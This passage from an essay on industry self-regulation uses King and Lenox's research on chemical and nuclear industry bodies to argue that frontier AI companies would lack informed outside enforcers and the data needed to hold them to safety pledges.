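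Self-regulation failed in these industries when no independent body could both see what a company was doing and act on it. Anyone could look up a chemical plant's reported emissions, but the trade association did not use them to remove its worst members. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX but had not seen what the software could do. Under Europe's first disinformation code, outsiders lacked both the data to see what companies were doing and the power to act on it.

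King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", and they contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry. Nuclear operators have their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the political scientist Joseph Rees considers highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its private assessment of an operator, and in one case the commission inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Operators could largely police themselves because they knew the commission might use its legal power if they failed.

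The outsider can be a campaign group instead of a government agency. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that pressure from such groups can also discipline members, and that the better programmes use impartial checks. Both the pressure and the checks depend on information, and a campaign group cannot order a company to stop.

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, and an accident at one could damage them all. King and Lenox note that regulation limited economic competition between nuclear operators, so an operator lost little by helping or reporting another. AI developers, by contrast, compete hard for customers and investors, and would probably be much less willing to share their weaknesses with a body their rivals helped to run.

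Outsiders would also know less about AI. King and Lenox could study chemical companies only because a federal law made each factory report its emissions to the Toxics Release Inventory, and they warn that similar research would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no equivalent inventory. Researchers will not be able to use California's anonymised totals of incident reports to tell whether companies that sign safety pledges are safer than those that do not.
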